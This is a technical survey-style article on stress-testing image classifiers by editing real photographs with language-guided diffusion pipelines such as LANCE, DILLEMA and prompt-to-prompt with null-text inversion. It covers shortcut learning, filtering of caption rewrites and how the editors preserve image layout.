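# Testing image classifiers with language-specified edits of real photographs

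## Testing a classifier by changing one thing in a photograph

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list of classes. Developers usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures in a test set that it labels correctly. Another kind of test makes an attribute edit to a real photograph, changing one describable property (the background, a colour, an object standing nearby), and checks whether the classifier's label changes. The edit is label-preserving if the original label is still correct afterwards, and a good classifier should then assign both pictures the same label.

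Making such edits by hand is slow, so researchers have turned to generative models. The best-known example is LANCE (language-guided counterfactual images), which Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) built at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *LANCE* shows a photograph of huskies pulling a sled. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, correctly labels it "dog sled". When a text-guided editor, a generative model that changes an image to fit a piece of text, turns the huskies into schnauzers, the network no longer returns the right label.

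Prabhu and colleagues suspect that confidence in "dog sled" fell for the schnauzer because few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs. That error is forgivable, since schnauzers rarely pull sleds. But confidence also fell markedly when the new breed was another popular sled dog, which is harder to excuse.

### Why ordinary accuracy misses the problem

ResNet-50 classified the original photograph correctly, so an ordinary test counts it as a success. But researchers usually gather one large pool of pictures and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so any pattern in the training set also appears in the test set. If nearly every sled in the pool has huskies in front of it, a network that responds to huskies will score about as well as one that responds to sleds. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes. If 48 of the 50 dog-sled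 pictures showed huskies, a network that failed on every other breed would get only two pictures wrong, which would lower its accuracy by four percentage points on that class and 0.004 points overall.

A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer. At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, going by location, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Telling these rules apart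 requires a picture that breaks one of the regularities, because all three rules give the same answer on every picture with the original layout.

The same paper gives examples from real systems. Classifiers that recognize cows on grass fail to recognize them at the beach, and a pneumonia detector was found to be detecting a metal token that identified the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that bigger datasets will solve the problem, because cows graze on grass and a larger collection will mostly contain more cows on grass.

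One way to break a regularity is to find photographs that lack it. *Spurious ImageNet* is a set of real pictures that show a suspected cue without the object it usually accompanies. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), the paper that introduced the set, reports that every model it tested that was trained only on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet relied heavily on such cues. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that objects in ImageNet tend to be large and in the middle of the frame, and that the strength of misleading background cues varies with the object's size and position.

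Found photographs are real, but someone has to suspect that a classifier relies on a cue before collecting pictures of it, and any two photographs differ in many ways besides that cue. An edited image can be compared with its original. Any difference in the classifier's output must then come from the requested change, provided that the editor changed nothing else, which is far from certain.

### Confidence, top-1 and top-5

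For each picture, ResNet-50 gives every class a confidence between 0 and 1, and the confidences add up to 1. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the true class has the highest confidence, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest.

Both are coarse. If confidence in "dog sled" drops from 0.95 to 0.55, neither one moves. So Prabhu and colleagues also compute, for each pair of images, the quantity

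$$\Delta p = |\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,|$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ the edited image and $y$ the true class. Averaged over many pairs, this gives the classifier's sensitivity to a type of edit. The absolute value means that an edit which raises the confidence counts as much as one which lowers it, so a large average is a sign of dependence and not necessarily of error.

ImageNet's classes include many breeds of dog, so in the dog-sled case some of the confidence lost from "dog sled" may have moved to a schnauzer class, which is also a correct label for the edited picture. Husky classes compete with "dog sled" in the original photograph too, so this probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it is a reason to check where the lost confidence went as well as how much was lost. Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the label, since changing the breed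 leaves "dog sled" correct but makes "Siberian husky" wrong.

### Diffusion models and CLIP

The edited images come from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to undo noise. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the noising step as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

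Here $x_0$ is a clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so noise gradually replaces the picture. During training, a network learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A caption can steer the removal towards a particular scene. Editing a real photograph is harder because the model must first find noise and settings that would reproduce it, a step known as inversion.

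CLIP does a different job: it measures how well a picture and a text match. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that both produce an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space. Training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The yardstick, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains, is cosine similarity:

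$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. CLIP can act as a classifier. A user embeds the names of all the classes, compares each with the embedding of the picture, and converts the similarities into confidences. Editing pipelines more often use CLIP to score how well an edited image fits the new description.

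### One pass through the pipeline

LANCE tests a classifier on a photograph in five stages. A captioning model first describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one thing in the description: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the kind of picture (from a photograph to a painting, for example). In the sled photograph, "husky" becomes "schnauzer". A filter removes rewrites that change the class label. The diffusion model then produces an edited image from the original photograph and the new description, and a check based on CLIP discards the result if the image did not change in the same direction as the text. Finally, LANCE runs the classifier on both images and compares its outputs.

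Prabhu and colleagues began with 750 photographs from 15 ImageNet classes and ended up with 781 edited images. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the edited images than on the originals.

LANCE uses the classifier only in the last stage, after choosing, making and filtering the edits, although the published algorithm lists it among the inputs. One batch of edited images can therefore test any number of classifiers. The paper's criticism of existing benchmarks is that they are static across models, but LANCE's images are also the same for every model. Anyone can, however, run LANCE again on other photographs, with other kinds of change. Other methods use the classifier's scores to guide the choice of edits, as the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does.

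### What language adds

Two other methods from 2023 edit images for the same purpose but don't use a language model to propose the change. Comparing each with LANCE shows an advantage or a drawback of LANCE.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a fixed benchmark, *ImageNet-E*, by applying 11 transformations to each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals, which tend to appear in nature without messy backgrounds. The benchmark contains 47,872 images in 373 classes. Each photograph needs a mask that marks the object's pixels. The software uses the mask to cut the animal out, fill the hole, and put the animal back smaller, larger, rotated or somewhere else, while a diffusion model blends the seams. To change the background, the method uses a measure of fine detail to guide the diffusion model towards busier or plainer scenery.

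Busier backgrounds lowered the classifiers' top-1 accuracy by 9.23 percentage points on average. Shrinking the animal to 5% of the pixels lowered it by 18.34 points, although people can still recognise the animal at that size. Li and colleagues also ran a reconstruction control, in which the diffusion model adds noise to the photograph and removes it again with no change requested. ResNet-50 lost 1.97 points on the control and 13.35 on the busier backgrounds, so passing the photograph through the diffusion model does not explain most of the drop. A version of ResNet-50 hardened against adversarial pixel noise lost 18.99 points on average, compared with 15.72 for the ordinary version.

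These measurements are well controlled. The mask keeps the animal unchanged while the background changes, which preserves the label far more reliably than a caption can. But the benchmark varies only background, size, position and direction. Changing the breed of dog in front of a sled, for example, would require designing a new transformation.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, let the user name the attributes in words. Their system, ZOOM, works with StyleGAN, an older type of generator that specialises in one kind of subject, such as human or animal faces, and builds a picture from a list of adjustable style values. To find the adjustment for eyeglasses, ZOOM subtracts the CLIP embedding of "a face" from that of "a face with eyeglasses" and translates the difference into style values. It then uses the classifier's gradients, which measure how each small adjustment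 changes the output, to search for the strength of edit that pushes the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer. One penalty preserves the overall structure of the picture. Another preserves the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect, which discourages the search from changing an eyeglasses classifier's answer by removing the glasses.

ZOOM produces a bar chart with one sensitivity score per attribute. To check whether the scores are meaningful, Luo and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier of perceived age on biased data. The training set held 10,000 young faces with bangs and 10,000 older faces without, but only 100 young faces without bangs and 100 older faces with them. ZOOM gave bangs the highest score, as it should have. This is a good check, but it is only possible when the experimenter has planted the shortcut.

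ZOOM's weakness is that it tests only the attributes its user lists, so it would miss the effect of a dog's breed if the user never suspected that breed mattered. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the user needs some knowledge of the domain, that their generator struggles with images unlike those it was trained on, and that they assume CLIP is unbiased. ZOOM also starts from images generated by StyleGAN, not from photographs.

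LANCE doesn't need masks or a list, because the caption supplies things to change and the language model supplies the changes. However, it can only make changes that people put into words. It is easy to write "a schnauzer instead of a husky", but captions don't normally specify that a dog fills 5% of the frame.

### A stress test is not a counterfactual explanation

Prabhu and colleagues call their edited images "counterfactual", a word that already had a neighbouring use. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining an automated decision by the smallest change that would have led to a different one. Their example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For a classifier $f$ and a photograph $x$, this becomes a search for an image $x'$ that minimises

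$$\lambda \cdot L_{\text{pred}}(f(x'), y') + D(x', x)$$

in the notation of Oueslati and colleagues, lightly simplified. The first term measures how far the prediction still is from a chosen target class $y'$, the second how far the image has strayed from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The result should also look plausible, because otherwise the cheapest solution is often a dusting of invisible noise, which fools the classifier and explains nothing.

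Diffusion models help make the edited images plausible. According to *FiRe* (2026), DiME was the first method to steer a diffusion model with the gradients of the classifier under study. It takes around 1,800 steps per image, according to Oueslati and colleagues. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the approach to arbitrary ImageNet classifiers and obtained realistic images of the target class. Diffusion-based methods typically use gradients, but some newer ones steer by text instead. They can still make unintended changes to the image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast methods change a person's gender along with the hair colour.

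Counterfactual explanations and stress tests differ mainly in whether the edit may change the correct label. For a classifier that detects smiles, a counterfactual explanation may bend the lips until the prediction flips. By then the person has stopped smiling, so the classifier has made no mistake, and the image shows what it responds to. A stress test changes the hair colour, leaves the mouth alone and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it should. An unchanged prediction is therefore a good result for the classifier in a stress test, but it means that a counterfactual explanation has failed.

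ZOOM falls between the two, since it uses the classifier's gradients to search for edits that flip the prediction but tries to keep the true label fixed. Its scores are therefore close to the worst case for each attribute, while LANCE's are averages over the edits the language model proposed, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. *SABRE* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. Some of its edits remove an object or change an attribute that the question asks about, so the correct answer changes, and the model fails if its answer stays the same.

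## Captioning the image and proposing a change

The captions and the edits made to them determine what LANCE can discover. A classifier may depend on the colour of the sky, but LANCE will miss this unless the caption mentions the sky and a language model changes how it is described.

### From photograph to caption

LANCE uses BLIP-2 to caption the image. The caption must be 20 to 100 words long, with a minimum because the next stage can only replace what the caption mentions. BLIP-2 writes the caption using beam search, which keeps the five highest-scoring partial captions at each word, extends them all, and returns the best one at the end.

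A model that has to keep writing may repeat itself. Prabhu and colleagues mention a high repetition penalty for this reason, but their listed setting is 1.0, which means no penalty in most text-generation software.

It is also unclear whether BLIP-2 receives the class label along with the photograph. The paper's introduction describes captions conditioned on the label, but the published algorithm gives BLIP-2 only the photograph. This matters because a caption generated from the photograph alone may not name the labelled object, and a rewrite can then remove the object without changing any word that resembles its name.

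### Five types of change

The table shows what each of LANCE's five types of change does to the caption "a hockey puck sitting on top of a wooden table". It also shows how many rewrites of each type LANCE's language model produced for ImageNet captions, and how many out of 100 made the intended type of change when Prabhu and colleagues checked them by hand.

| Type | Example | Rewrites | Correct |
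|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | hockey puck → basketball, lacrosse ball | 6,200 | 92% |
| Object | wooden table → marble table, stone wall | 4,800 | 84% |
| Adjective | hockey puck → large hockey puck, rustic hockey puck | 7,100 | 82% |
| Domain | a painting of a hockey puck, a 3D model of a hockey puck | 3,400 | 98% |
| Background | in a busy hockey arena, during a thunderstorm | 14,100 | 92% |

"Domain" here means the kind of picture. Background edits are the most numerous, probably because LANCE uses two prompts for them, one about the place and one about the weather. The language model wrote about 35,600 rewrites, so very few led to any of the 781 edited images in the final test set.

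Editing the subject of a photograph is risky because the subject may also be the object the classifier should recognise. In the sled photograph, the huskies are the subject but the label refers to the sled, so changing the breed is a fair test. In the hockey puck photograph, the puck is both the subject and the labelled object, so replacing it with a basketball makes the label wrong. The language model suggested this edit anyway, so a later filter has to remove it.

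Prabhu and colleagues don't claim that their five types cover everything. They name camera angle and lighting as types that a user could add.

### Training the language model that proposes changes

LANCE needs a language model that changes one part of a sentence and leaves the rest unchanged. To get examples of such edits, Prabhu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 turbo, an OpenAI model, randomly chosen captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

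The prompt for subject edits begins "Generate all possible variations by changing only the subject of the provided sentence", and then gives an example in which "A man walking a dog" becomes "A woman walking a dog". The prompt for adjectives permits "only adding or altering a single adjective or attribute". The prompt for objects first explains how the object of a sentence differs from its subject. Prabhu and colleagues found that including a couple of examples in the prompt greatly improved the results.

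GPT-3.5 turbo produced about 600 rewrites, 200 for backgrounds and 100 for each of the other types. They became the training data for LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta with seven billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card. LANCE doesn't retrain the whole model. It uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

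$$W_{\text{new}} = W + AB$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$. LANCE sets $r$ to 8 and corrects one large matrix in each layer, made up of the layer's query, key and value matrices side by side. In LLaMA-7B that matrix is 4,096 by 12,288 and holds about 50 million numbers. $A$ and $B$ together hold 131,072, or 0.26% as many. The model can already write English, so the correction mainly has to determine what it changes and what it leaves alone, and 600 examples can be enough for that.

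The examples differ somewhat from the captions the model has to edit, however. People wrote the MS COCO captions, usually in about ten words, while BLIP-2's captions have at least 20. Longer sentences contain more nouns that the model could mistake for the object. In the hand check, most failures among object and adjective edits came from picking the wrong word. Typically, the rewrite was reasonable but changed something irrelevant. Such an edit could still serve as a test, but LANCE would file the result under the wrong type, which makes comparisons between types, such as adjectives and backgrounds, less reliable.

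To test whether the trained model helped, Prabhu and colleagues built a simpler version, LANCE-R. It hides a random word of the caption, skipping words like "the", and uses a gap-filling language model to replace it with a different one. All four classifiers in the study had lower top-1 accuracy on LANCE's edits than on LANCE-R's.

The trained model's captions (LANCE) don't read any better than the random ones (LANCE-R). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so lower values mean more natural text. The original captions scored 17.1, LANCE-R's 18.3 and LANCE's 18.6. The larger drop in accuracy with LANCE must therefore have some other cause, most likely the choice of what to change.

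### The text filter

Before LANCE makes any image, it filters the rewrites by comparing the meanings of phrases, using embeddings from the text model Sentence-BERT. It drops a rewrite if the edited words are too similar to the class label. This is meant to prevent "dog" from becoming "cat" in a photograph labelled "dog". It also drops a rewrite if the new words are too similar to the ones they replace, since such an edit would hardly change the picture. The listed similarity threshold is 0.5.

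In the published algorithm, the label check instead compares the entire rewritten caption with the label and keeps the caption only if the two are dissimilar. Taken literally, this could discard "schnauzers pulling a dog sled" because it still mentions the dog sled, so the description is probably shorthand for comparing only the edited words.

Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 rewrites by hand, 100 of each type, and found that 89% made the type of change the prompt asked for. They also decided by hand which of the 500 the filter should have dropped, and report that the filter had a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 98.4%.

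Prabhu and colleagues report 99.0% precision and 97.0% recall for the filter on subject edits, but they probably counted every correct decision as a hit, whether it was to keep a rewrite or to drop it. Normally, precision would be the share of dropped rewrites that had changed the label, and recall the share of label-changing rewrites that the filter dropped. The published figures fit only one breakdown of 100 rewrites: 96 hits, one rewrite wrongly dropped and three wrongly kept. If all 96 hits were correctly dropped rewrites, 99 of the 100 subject edits would have changed the label, which is hard to believe.

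On that reading, about 8 of the 500 rewrites changed the label and got past the filter, and the filter removed about 14 good ones. Those error rates are low, but we can't tell from them what fraction of the label-changing rewrites the filter catches, because many of the hits may be harmless rewrites that almost any filter would have kept.

Most of the rewrites that got through the filter were subject and object edits. One photograph with the class label "space bar" showed a typewriter, which a rewrite changed to a painting. Paintings don't usually have space bars, but the filter compares word meanings and can't detect that one object is part of another. It passed the rewrite because neither "typewriter" nor "painting" is close in meaning to "space bar".

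LANCE's released code can load saved captions and rewrites instead of generating new ones. A user can therefore read the rewrites and remove bad ones before editing any images, or give the same rewrites to two different image editors.

### Telling the language model what the label is

LANCE's prompts don't mention the classifier's task, so nothing in them steers the language model away from the hockey puck. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes the task in every prompt. The system, from the Politecnico di Milano, is a form of metamorphic testing, a software-testing method in which the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the correct output unchanged, and so doesn't have to work out that output again.

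DILLEMA also starts from a BLIP-2 caption, but a longer one, with several sentences that each describe a different aspect of the scene. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 then does three tasks in turn, which Baresi and colleagues illustrate with the caption "a gray car driving down a foggy street".

1. The first prompt states the task and the caption, and asks which elements could change without altering the ground truth. For a classifier that should recognise cars, the model might return "gray car" and "foggy".
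2. The second prompt asks for alternatives to these keywords. The model might offer "red car" for the first, and "rainy" or "snowy" for the second.
3. The third prompt asks for a new caption that applies some of the alternatives. The result is "A red car driving down a snowy street".

Each prompt includes one worked example that shows the expected format. If a program can't parse the answer, DILLEMA repeats the request with a different random seed each time until it gets an answer the program can parse. The language model needs no fine-tuning, and there is no separate text filter.

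The finished caption changes both the car's colour and the weather. If a classifier recognises the gray car in fog but not the red car in snow, the cause could be the colour, the snow or the combination. To separate them, a tester also needs a red car in fog and a gray car in snow. DILLEMA can produce these captions because the user controls how many alternatives go into each one. Baresi and colleagues present this as a choice between small changes and more diverse scenes, but measuring sensitivity to one attribute requires the small changes.

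The language model rewrites the whole sentence, whereas a simple program would just swap words. Baresi and colleagues explain why with the caption "a road in a tundra covered in snow during a snowy day". Replacing "tundra" with "desert" would put the desert under snow, which is unlikely. A language model can fix this by removing the snow as well, but then both the terrain and the weather have changed, so it is sometimes impossible to keep the scene realistic while changing only one thing.

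Stating the task also lets the same system test different kinds of model. For a car classifier, an edit only has to keep the car. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an edit to a street scene has to keep the road, cars, pedestrians and traffic signals, though their colours may change.

How well this protects the label depends on how precisely the prompt names it. In one of DILLEMA's illustrations, a yellow bird turns blue and remains a "bird". But ImageNet's bird classes are more specific, such as goldfinch, jay and indigo bunting, and a blue goldfinch is no longer clearly a goldfinch. People who checked DILLEMA's edited ImageNet images found that the label still applied to 299 of 300 chosen at random, but to only 82.7% of a sample that ResNet-18 had misclassified.

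### What a caption can't deliver

A captioner describes the prominent features of a picture, which often don't include the shortcuts a classifier relies on. LANCE would have trouble testing the pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token, because a caption like "a chest X-ray of an adult patient" leaves the language model no mention of the token to edit.

The same problem arises in *ReasonEdit* (2026), a method for correcting the answers of vision-language models (models that take both images and text). It generates new pictures from captions, which often omit details needed to answer a question about the picture. So it appends a person's written reasoning, which contains those details, to each caption. That works when the question is known in advance, but a search for unknown shortcuts has no such question.

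Details missing from the caption limit additions less than removals. LANCE's prompts let the language model add an adjective, a place or weather that isn't in the caption, so it can propose mountains behind a dog even when the caption doesn't describe the background. But it can't propose removing something the caption omits, and it can't check whether the mountains are already in the photograph.

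Other properties, such as the exact texture of a wall or the way a shadow falls, are hard to describe even though they are easy to see. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that specifying edits in language may exclude changes to these properties.

*VLTest* (2026) edits images without using words. An encoder divides an image into a grid and gives each cell a code from a fixed list, so each code acts as a reusable "visual word". VLTest replaces one code with another wherever it occurs, and a decoder turns the new grid back into a picture. Replacing a frequent code changes a large region. Filters then remove variants whose correct answer probably differs from the original's.

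Replacing codes can produce changes that no caption would suggest, but it comes with no description of them. If a classifier fails after "foggy" becomes "snowy", the tester has a hypothesis to try on other photographs. After a code replacement, someone has to look at the picture and work out what changed. The edits also extend beyond the chosen cells, because the decoder's output for each cell depends partly on its neighbours.

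Language also permits changes that a picture can't show. One of LANCE's rewrites changed "photo" to "video", which makes sense in a sentence but not in a still image. Another changed a boy in the back seat to "driver in the back seat". If an edit like this isn't filtered out and the picture stays the same, the classifier's answer will too. The classifier then appears robust to a change that never took place, and the pair lowers its average sensitivity.

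### Saying what must stay the same

A rewritten caption describes the whole desired picture. The editor has to infer the change from the two captions, and neither caption requires the rest of the photograph to stay the same. Many newer pipelines write an edit instruction instead, and the more careful ones also list what to preserve.

*SABRE*, which builds tests for vision-language models, has one of the most complete specification formats. The user describes the kind of test in ordinary language, and GPT-5.4 writes a specification for each test case, with separate fields for the original image, the edit, the questions, the correct answers and what a human reviewer should check. A program rejects any specification that has missing fields or repeats an earlier one, and returns it to GPT-5.4 with an explanation.

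One specification describes a busy warehouse with a single roll of masking tape on a lower shelf. The edit instruction begins "Replace only the masking tape with one plain bagel at the same location", then requires all other objects, the people, the lighting and the camera properties to stay the same. Four yes-or-no questions cover whether the tape and the bagel are visible in each image. The correct answers are that only the tape is visible in the original and only the bagel in the edited version. A reviewer gets directions to the shelf and must confirm that the bagel replaced the tape.

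The specification can be this exact because GPT-5.4 writes it before there is any image. The model specifies the tape on the shelf instead of having to identify it, and an image generator then has to produce the scene. SABRE also accepts real photographs, but it avoids the problem of captions mainly by inventing the scene. A test that starts from an existing photograph still needs a way to identify what the photograph contains.

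### Proposers that view the photograph

The obvious remedy is to give the photograph itself to the model that proposes the change. Vision-language models can now caption an image and propose a change in one step, and some recent pipelines no longer use a separate captioner.

*ProgressLM* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B to propose edits to photographs that show a stage of a practical task. The model receives the photograph, the task's goal and the list of steps, including the step shown. It chooses one of three editing strategies and writes an instruction of at most 20 words that would make the photograph violate that step. An editor carries out the instruction, and people inspect the result.

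Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, combine a view of the photograph with detailed instructions. Their proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, sees a photograph, a multiple-choice question about it and the correct answer. It picks a wrong answer that a single local edit could make true. It then writes two to four sentences that must do the following:

- name what is in the picture now and where it is;
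- describe what it should become, in the same pose, size and position;
- tie the material and style to the original;
- list what must not change, including the background, framing and lighting.

The proposer has to name what is currently there, so it must find something in the photograph before proposing to change it. This guards against one weakness of captions. The proposer may decline if no wrong answer is suitable, and it rates how easy the edit would be on a scale from 1 to 5.

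Sun and colleagues started with 5,079 questions. The image editor produced a result for 4,396 of them, and 2,959 pairs passed a check by another vision-language model, an overall yield of 58.3%. These counts don't separate poor proposals from good ones that the editor carried out badly.

Both pipelines propose edits meant to change the correct answer. Most of the rules that Sun and colleagues wrote would carry over to a label-preserving test, but the proposer would have to look instead for an attribute that the label doesn't depend on. Checking the result would probably be harder, because evidence for the label may be spread across much of the picture, while a checker can confirm that an answer has flipped by looking at one place.

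Even a proposer that sees the photograph won't suggest every kind of change. Sun and colleagues tell theirs to reject edits that depend on tiny details or on a different camera viewpoint. These rules are sensible for getting clean edits, but they exclude edits involving a small token on an X-ray, just as a caption that doesn't mention the token would.

Detailed instructions can also cause problems when the edits are checked. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) uses edited images to predict when robots will fail, and a vision-language model checks whether each edit worked. When the checker received the editor's full instruction, it could become too strict and reject many acceptable images. The paper therefore gives the full instruction only to the editor and gives the checker a short version, such as "change the colour of the pink mat".

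## How text-guided editors carry out a change

A new caption doesn't specify which parts of the photograph to keep, so the editor needs another way to preserve them. LANCE's editor reuses the internal layout of the original picture. InstructPix2Pix, which follows instructions, takes the photograph itself as an input. DILLEMA extracts the photograph's outlines and generates a new picture that fits them.

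### Why one new word produces a different picture

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady et al., 2022) shows that a diffusion model generates completely different layouts for "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake", even from the same starting noise. Adding "white" to the prompt "dog" often changes the dog's shape as well.

This happens because each denoising step depends on both the caption and the result of the previous step. A new word slightly alters the first step, so the second step starts from a different picture, and the differences accumulate. The early steps also settle the layout, so the two cakes already have different shapes before any detail appears.

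Some editors have the user mask the region to change, and the model leaves everything outside it alone. But drawing masks is slow, and the model discards whatever lies under the mask, including the object's shape, so it can't, for example, change only the object's texture.

### Prompt-to-prompt

Prompt-to-prompt, a method developed by Hertz and colleagues, holds the layout steady without a mask. It intervenes in the model's cross-attention layers, where the caption enters the model.

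In these layers, each location in the unfinished picture takes in information from the words of the caption. The model computes a matrix of queries $Q$ from the picture, with one row per location. From the caption it computes a matrix of keys $K$ and a matrix of values $V$, each with one row per token (a word or part of a word). It then combines them:

$$M = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = MV$$

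Here $d$ is the length of each query and key. The softmax makes each row of $M$ a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at location $i$. The column for "bear", laid out as a picture, shows where the bear is. So $M$ determines where each word acts, and $V$ determines what it contributes. *A Survey of Multimodal-Guided Image Editing with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) also draws this distinction.

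Prompt-to-prompt takes the maps in $M$ from the original caption and the values in $V$ from the new one. It generates both pictures together from the same noise, and at each step it does the following:

1. It denoises the original picture with the original caption and stores the maps, $M_t$.
2. It runs the same step on the new picture with the new caption, which gives another set of maps, $M_t^*$.
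3. It combines the two sets into $\hat{M}_t$, using a rule that depends on the kind of edit.
4. It repeats the step on the new picture with the maps $\hat{M}_t$ and the new caption's values.

In the sled photograph, the maps for "husky" therefore place the schnauzers where the huskies were. When one word replaces another like this, the rule is

$$\hat{M}_t = \begin{cases} M_t & \text{if } t \ge \tau \\ M_t^* & \text{if } t < \tau \end{cases}$$

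The step number $t$ counts down during denoising, so the editor uses the original maps in the early steps, when the layout forms, and switches to the new caption's maps once $t$ falls below $\tau$. The new object needs those later steps to get its own shape. When Hertz and colleagues asked for a car in place of a bicycle but used the original maps throughout, the result was still a bicycle.

When the edit adds a phrase, such as "in the snow", the rule uses the original maps only for the words that both captions share. The new words get their own maps. Another rule multiplies the map of a single word by a number between −2 and 2, which strengthens or weakens that word's effect. Hertz and colleagues used it to control how much snow lay on a mountain. A tester could use the same rule to see whether a classifier's confidence falls gradually or suddenly as the snow gets deeper.

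Prompt-to-prompt can't move an object to another part of the picture, so it can't reproduce ImageNet-E's tests of position. Its attention maps are also coarse because the cross-attention layers work on a shrunken version of the picture. That limits how precisely it can confine an edit to a small detail.

### Finding the noise behind a photograph

Prompt-to-prompt must regenerate the original picture from its starting noise to record the attention maps. That noise is known if the model generated the picture, but for a photograph it must first be estimated by inversion.

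LANCE uses Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the picture called the latent. An encoder turns the pixels into this smaller array of numbers, and a decoder turns it back into pixels. Even a perfect inversion can only restore what survives the compression, so very fine detail may change before any editing begins.

The usual starting point for inversion is DDIM, a way of denoising that adds no fresh randomness. Given a noisy latent $z_t$ and the model's noise prediction $\epsilon_t$, DDIM first estimates the clean latent and then adds back slightly less noise than before:

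$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t$$

The same starting noise and caption always produce the same picture, so the process can be run backwards. DDIM inversion starts from the photograph's latent and replaces $t-1$ with $t+1$ in the second formula, so each step adds a little noise instead of removing it.

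The reversal is approximate. Undoing a denoising step exactly requires the noise prediction for the noisier latent, which the model hasn't computed yet, so it uses the prediction for the current latent instead. With small steps the two predictions are close, and each step introduces only a small error.

### Why guidance spoils the inversion

Those small errors become a problem because of classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes the picture follow the caption more closely. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the caption $C$ and once with an empty text $\varnothing$. It then exaggerates the difference:

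$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_C - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

With a guidance weight $w$ of 1, the result is the prediction with the caption. Stable Diffusion's default weight of 7.5 makes the caption's effect 7.5 times as large. Edits need a large weight because otherwise the change in the caption has too little influence on the picture.

A large weight also magnifies the errors of DDIM inversion. *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) reports that inverting with $w=1$ gives noise that is easy to edit but reproduces the photograph only roughly. Inverting with a large weight causes visible defects, and the noise may no longer resemble the random noise the model normally starts from, which makes editing harder.

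### Null-text inversion

Mokady and colleagues solve this by adjusting the empty text. They first run DDIM inversion with $w=1$ and record the latents along the way, $z_0^*, z_1^*, \ldots, z_T^*$. Then they start from the noisiest latent, $z_T^*$, and denoise it with $w=7.5$. Left alone, this second run would drift away from the recorded latents. So at each step, they adjust the embedding of the empty text to bring the run back:

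$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \left\| z_{t-1}^* - z_{t-1}(\bar{z}_t, \varnothing_t, C) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the corrected run's current latent, and $z_{t-1}(\cdot)$ is the result of one guided DDIM step from it. Each step has its own embedding $\varnothing_t$, initialized to the embedding found for the previous step. Using a single embedding for all steps worked much less well.

The optimisation changes neither the model nor the caption's embedding, which matters because the next stage swaps words in the caption. As an alternative, Mokady and colleagues tried optimising the embedding. The reconstructions were about as good, but the photographs became hard to edit because much of the visual information often ended up in one or a few tokens. If the token for "husky" also encoded the snow and the trees, replacing it would change them too.

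On 100 photographs from MS COCO, 250 rounds of optimisation gave a high-quality reconstruction in about a minute on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. After 500 rounds, the reconstruction was nearly as good as the encoder and decoder allow. One inversion is enough for any number of edits to the same photograph.

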